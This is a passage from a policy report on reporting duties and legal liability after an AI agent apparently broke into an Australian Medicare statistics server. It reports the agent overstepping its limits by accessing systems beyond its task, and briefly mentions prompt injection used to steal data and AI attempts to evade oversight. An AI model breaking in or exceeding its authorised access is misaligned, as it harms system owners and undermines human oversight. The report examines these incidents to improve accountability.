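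On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so the case for secrecy was weaker than it would have been while the flaw was open.

The shutdown came 88 days after the break-in, and OpenAI told no one at the agency for the first 83. Faster notice from OpenAI could have saved weeks, while a faster response by the agency would have saved only a few days. Both can improve with little effort. A system's owner can require that any message claiming someone ran commands on a server go the same day to a person who can switch that server off. An operator can send a first notice to both the owner and the national cyber security agency. The notice should include the system's name, the time and time zone, what the agent did, anything it left behind, what remains unknown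 and whom to call.

### Eighteen recommendations and no duty yet

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to Reuters, but Recommendation 3 only asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The full report remains unpublished, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

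A duty would have to come from legislation that the government announced the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed obligations for "frontier AI" companies, meaning those with the most advanced models:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
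- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards.

A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to do these things, and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for which companies the rules would cover. In September the government planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but by November it was planning to do so in 2027.

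If the eventual law gives companies three days from discovery to report, the same rule would have required OpenAI to write by 15 August, 26 days before it did. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery may favour a company that doesn't look very hard, so it needs to come with a duty to monitor. The proposed security controls might include one.

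A parliamentary committee on AI asked the government in a letter of 12 October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reports. Its final report, published in November with 46 recommendations, calls for clear reporting deadlines and for evaluators with "employee-like access". Piper Alderman notes that none of these recommendations changes the law.

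The committee also wants limited-use protection, which would stop regulators from using the information a company has to report to penalise it, but would still let them investigate independently. Companies would have less reason to hide incidents or to delay notices until their lawyers are satisfied. But an independent case would be hard to build, because the best evidence of what an agent did is usually in the company's own logs. The rapid review had recommended exploring such protection for reports of incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses, but the government's announcement didn't address it.

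A reporting rule could reasonably cover attempts that a person has confirmed, whether or not they succeeded. Near misses matter especially for agents, and a duty to report only successful breaches would exclude the failed attempts on Data USA and the US Department of Education. A duty to report every alert would be worse, since nearly all of the 10,094 alerts in the invented example were false.

As outlined, the Australian duties would fall only on developers of frontier models. A travel firm whose booking agent runs on a smaller model, or an institute with a research agent, would apparently have no duty to notify the owner of a site its agent had attacked.

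### Reporting duties elsewhere, and what the developers want

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee on 6 October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to come up with a standard as it learned of the breaches, and that the law could set one. David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, said the company would be open to such laws. Anthropic's head of safeguards said a long internal investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

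Agreeing in principle commits the two companies to little. Both were also awaiting clearance for large Australian data centres in which they plan to be the main customers, so they had reason to agree. Their response to a bill with a deadline and a fine will be better evidence of their support.

Most laws elsewhere would probably not have compelled OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. The Straits Times reports that the United States has no system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, though a bill in Congress would require them to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report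 serious incidents, which it defines mainly by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in involving a few internal files from a statistics server would be unlikely to meet either definition.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on mandatory incident reporting in its chapter on gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing. That power would be more useful in a case like Medicare than the power to block a release, because OpenAI never released the model that broke in.

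### When no person meant the intrusion

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act sets much the same conditions. In the Medicare case, the people at OpenAI had asked for a spending figure, and the agent that chose to break in is not a legal person. A company can also be at fault if it authorised or permitted the act, even tacitly, but OpenAI says its models had no authorisation.

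No court has tested this argument on the Medicare case. Officials thought early on that a breach of Australian law was unlikely, and Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. According to Head Topics, a site that compiles other outlets' reports, the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't settle whether anyone committed an offence.

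Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses privacy law alongside criminal law, but privacy law offers little help here because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information.

The rapid review therefore suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. Since 2024, Australia has had a comparable offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke's reason for such a change was that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

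The offence is only under study, and much depends on its wording. "Reasonable steps" might include blocked outgoing traffic, narrow credentials and live monitoring, but courts would need a standard to judge them against. "Harm" is equally unclear, because Albanese himself called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

The focus on developers also fits some cases badly. In the PocketOS case, an offence aimed at the model's developer would fall on Anthropic, which controlled neither the stray token nor the backups. Such an offence would fit the Medicare case much better, because OpenAI made the model, set the task and ran the agent.

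Prompt injection is simpler in one respect, because someone who plants text to make an agent steal data has the intent that hacking laws require, though the police still have to find out who wrote it. The operator may also have to answer for giving the agent broad access, and civil claims for negligence don't depend on intent.

Australia also has a board that conducts no-fault reviews of significant cyber incidents and recommends improvements, according to Tony Burke's *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*. Such a review suits a case in which nobody meant harm, although an incident that its owner has rated "low" may not count as significant.

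Organisations that run agents can decide who answers for them without waiting for a law. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises naming an executive accountable for the risks of the organisation's own use of AI. The appointment does little good unless that person can also have an agent stopped at any hour.
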